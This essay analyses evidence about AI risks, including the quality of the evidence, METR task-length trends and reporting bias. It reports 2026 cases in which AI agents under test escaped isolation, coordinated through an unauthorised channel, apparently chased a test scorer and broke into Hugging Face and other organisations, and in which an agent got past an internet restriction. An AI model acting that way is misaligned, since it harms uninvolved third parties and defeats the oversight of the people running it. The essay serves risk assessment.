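In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

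On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. On 20 September OpenAI reported that an agent in training had got past a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that training run and said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models.

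These cases show that current AI systems can take harmful actions nobody authorised, against people who have nothing to do with the test. Before 2026, a sceptic could reasonably say that such behaviour appeared only in artificial exercises. The Hugging Face case is also evidence against relying on developers to notice quickly, since OpenAI didn't discover the attack until a week after it ended.

The agents in the July cases were taking hacking tests, so breaking into systems was close to what the developers had set them to do. The attacks are therefore less surprising than they would be from an agent doing bookkeeping. METR judged that the OpenAI agents seemed mainly to be working out how the test's scorer operated. It didn't describe a plan to escape human control permanently, which is reassuring, though it is less reassuring that a test score was enough to prompt an attack on another company.

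People stopped the agents each time, and none of the cases gives a probability of catastrophe. For such failures to lead to human extinction, an AI system would also have to keep going after people tried to stop it, gain much more power and use it in a way that killed everyone. The cases are evidence about the steps before those. By Carlsmith's rule, people who were sure that developers could contain their agents have more to reconsider than people who already expected such failures.

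### How quickly the systems change

METR measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human. In its January 2026 figures, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is about a sixtyfold increase in 29 months, or a doubling roughly every five months. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent figures by up to 20% but hardly changes that rate. In May 2026, it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

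A sixtyfold increase in task length does not mean that danger has grown by the same amount. METR's tasks involve software, and Hong's trial gives reason to doubt that skill on a computer carries over to a laboratory. The trend matters more for hacking and loss of control, because an agent that can work longer without help can do more before anybody notices a mistake.

It also means that evidence goes out of date quickly. If the doubling time stayed at five months, the length of task that models can manage would grow more than fivefold in a year, which is about how long good research often takes. Hong's trial ended in August 2025, and by the time its results appeared in February 2026, newer models had replaced the ones it tested.

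### What gets counted

An attack by 700 AI agents is more newsworthy than a graduate who never hears back about a job application. Newspapers don't report individual decisions not to hire someone, and the person turned down usually doesn't know whether AI was involved. People who judge AI by the news will therefore hear much more about agents than about hiring, although the hiring gap may affect far more people.

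Counting reports doesn't show how often AI systems go wrong unless someone also counts the occasions when nothing went wrong. Suppose a developer finds five unauthorised actions in 10,000 tests one year and ten in 100,000 tests the next. The number of incidents has doubled, but the rate has fallen from one in 2,000 to one in 10,000. A headline about the doubling could lead readers to think the agents had become less reliable, when they had become more reliable. But each attack on an outside company still harms that company, so twice as many incidents may mean twice as much harm even though the rate has fallen.

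The 700 agents at Hugging Face can be expressed as a share of the about 1,200 that took part in the test. But the 700 were in contact with each other, which makes them closer to one event than to 700 separate ones, so it would be misleading to say that more than half of agents attack when given the chance.

Selective reporting can make AI look safer too. Companies may prefer not to publish embarrassing failures, victims of fraud may be ashamed to come forward, and some unauthorised actions may leave no trace that anyone looks for. Anthropic's disclosure in July covered tests going back to April, so a count of public incidents in June would have missed them. A company that searches its records carefully and publishes what it finds will also look worse than one that doesn't search.

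Safety tests can also overstate the danger from the version of a model that the public uses, because researchers often switch off its safeguards to find out the worst it can do, as in Hong's trial. But tests find only the behaviour that someone thought to test for. OpenAI's evaluation was not designed to find out whether hundreds of agents would cooperate without permission.

Researchers who register their plans before collecting data have less room for this kind of selection. Hong's team had committed in advance to its main outcome, so it had to report a disappointing 5.2% against 6.6% instead of leading with the better result for growing cells. Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish their employment indicators continually, which makes it harder to quote only the months that suit an argument.

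### Why the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence

AI has not caused a catastrophe in the nearly four years since ChatGPT appeared, but that may just be luck. Even if the chance of a catastrophe had been 10% a year, which is extremely high, there would still have been about a 66% chance of getting through four years without one (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 99.6%. Someone who began by thinking those two rates equally likely should now give the higher rate a probability of about 40%, down from 50%.

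That calculation also assumes that the danger stays the same from year to year. A bridge that has carried cars safely for decades may still collapse under a heavy lorry. Models in 2023 could manage software tasks that take a person a few minutes. If only far more capable systems could cause a catastrophe, the absence of one so far gives someone who feared such systems in 2023 no reason to be calmer now.

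A quiet period does count against more specific fears. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it worried about misuse, such as mass-produced fake news. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. People who had expected GPT-2 to do serious damage were wrong and should have become less worried about models of similar ability, but they had learned very little about models that could attack another company's computers.

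A record of small failures is more informative than an empty one, because most routes to a very large harm pass through smaller harms. It would be good evidence of safety if millions of people gave agents wide access to their systems for several years, independent inspectors checked the records, and unauthorised actions became rarer as the agents grew more capable. The record from 2026 covers only a few months and contains several unauthorised actions, so it can't yet provide that evidence.

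The table sets out the four fears with the evidence for each, and gives observations that should make a person more worried or less.

| Fear | Evidence so far | Main uncertainty | What should change the level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes people's work | A 19% employment gap for Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs, but no economy-wide job losses and no spike in graduate unemployment | How much of the gap is due to AI and how much to remote work or other trends affecting graduates | **Raise:** the gap spreads to experienced workers, or dismissals increase. **Lower:** the gap closes while use of AI keeps growing |
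| AI manipulates politics | AI persuades better than expert humans in text conversations, but most of the effect fades within months | Whether it can reach enough voters, close enough to an election, to change their votes | **Raise:** a field experiment in a real campaign finds a clear change in votes. **Lower:** repeated conversations have no lasting effect |
| AI helps someone make a biological weapon | No detectable increase in beginners' success with mid-2025 models, and a developer's warning about well-resourced groups using a 2026 model | How much current models help, both beginners and people with training | **Raise:** a larger trial with current models finds a big increase in success. **Lower:** such a trial finds little benefit, with a narrow interval |
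| People lose control of AI | Agents in tests and training reached outside systems without permission, and people stopped them | Whether people could still stop much more capable agents | **Raise:** an agent keeps operating for weeks despite efforts to shut it down. **Lower:** independent checks find fewer unauthorised actions per task as agents become more capable |
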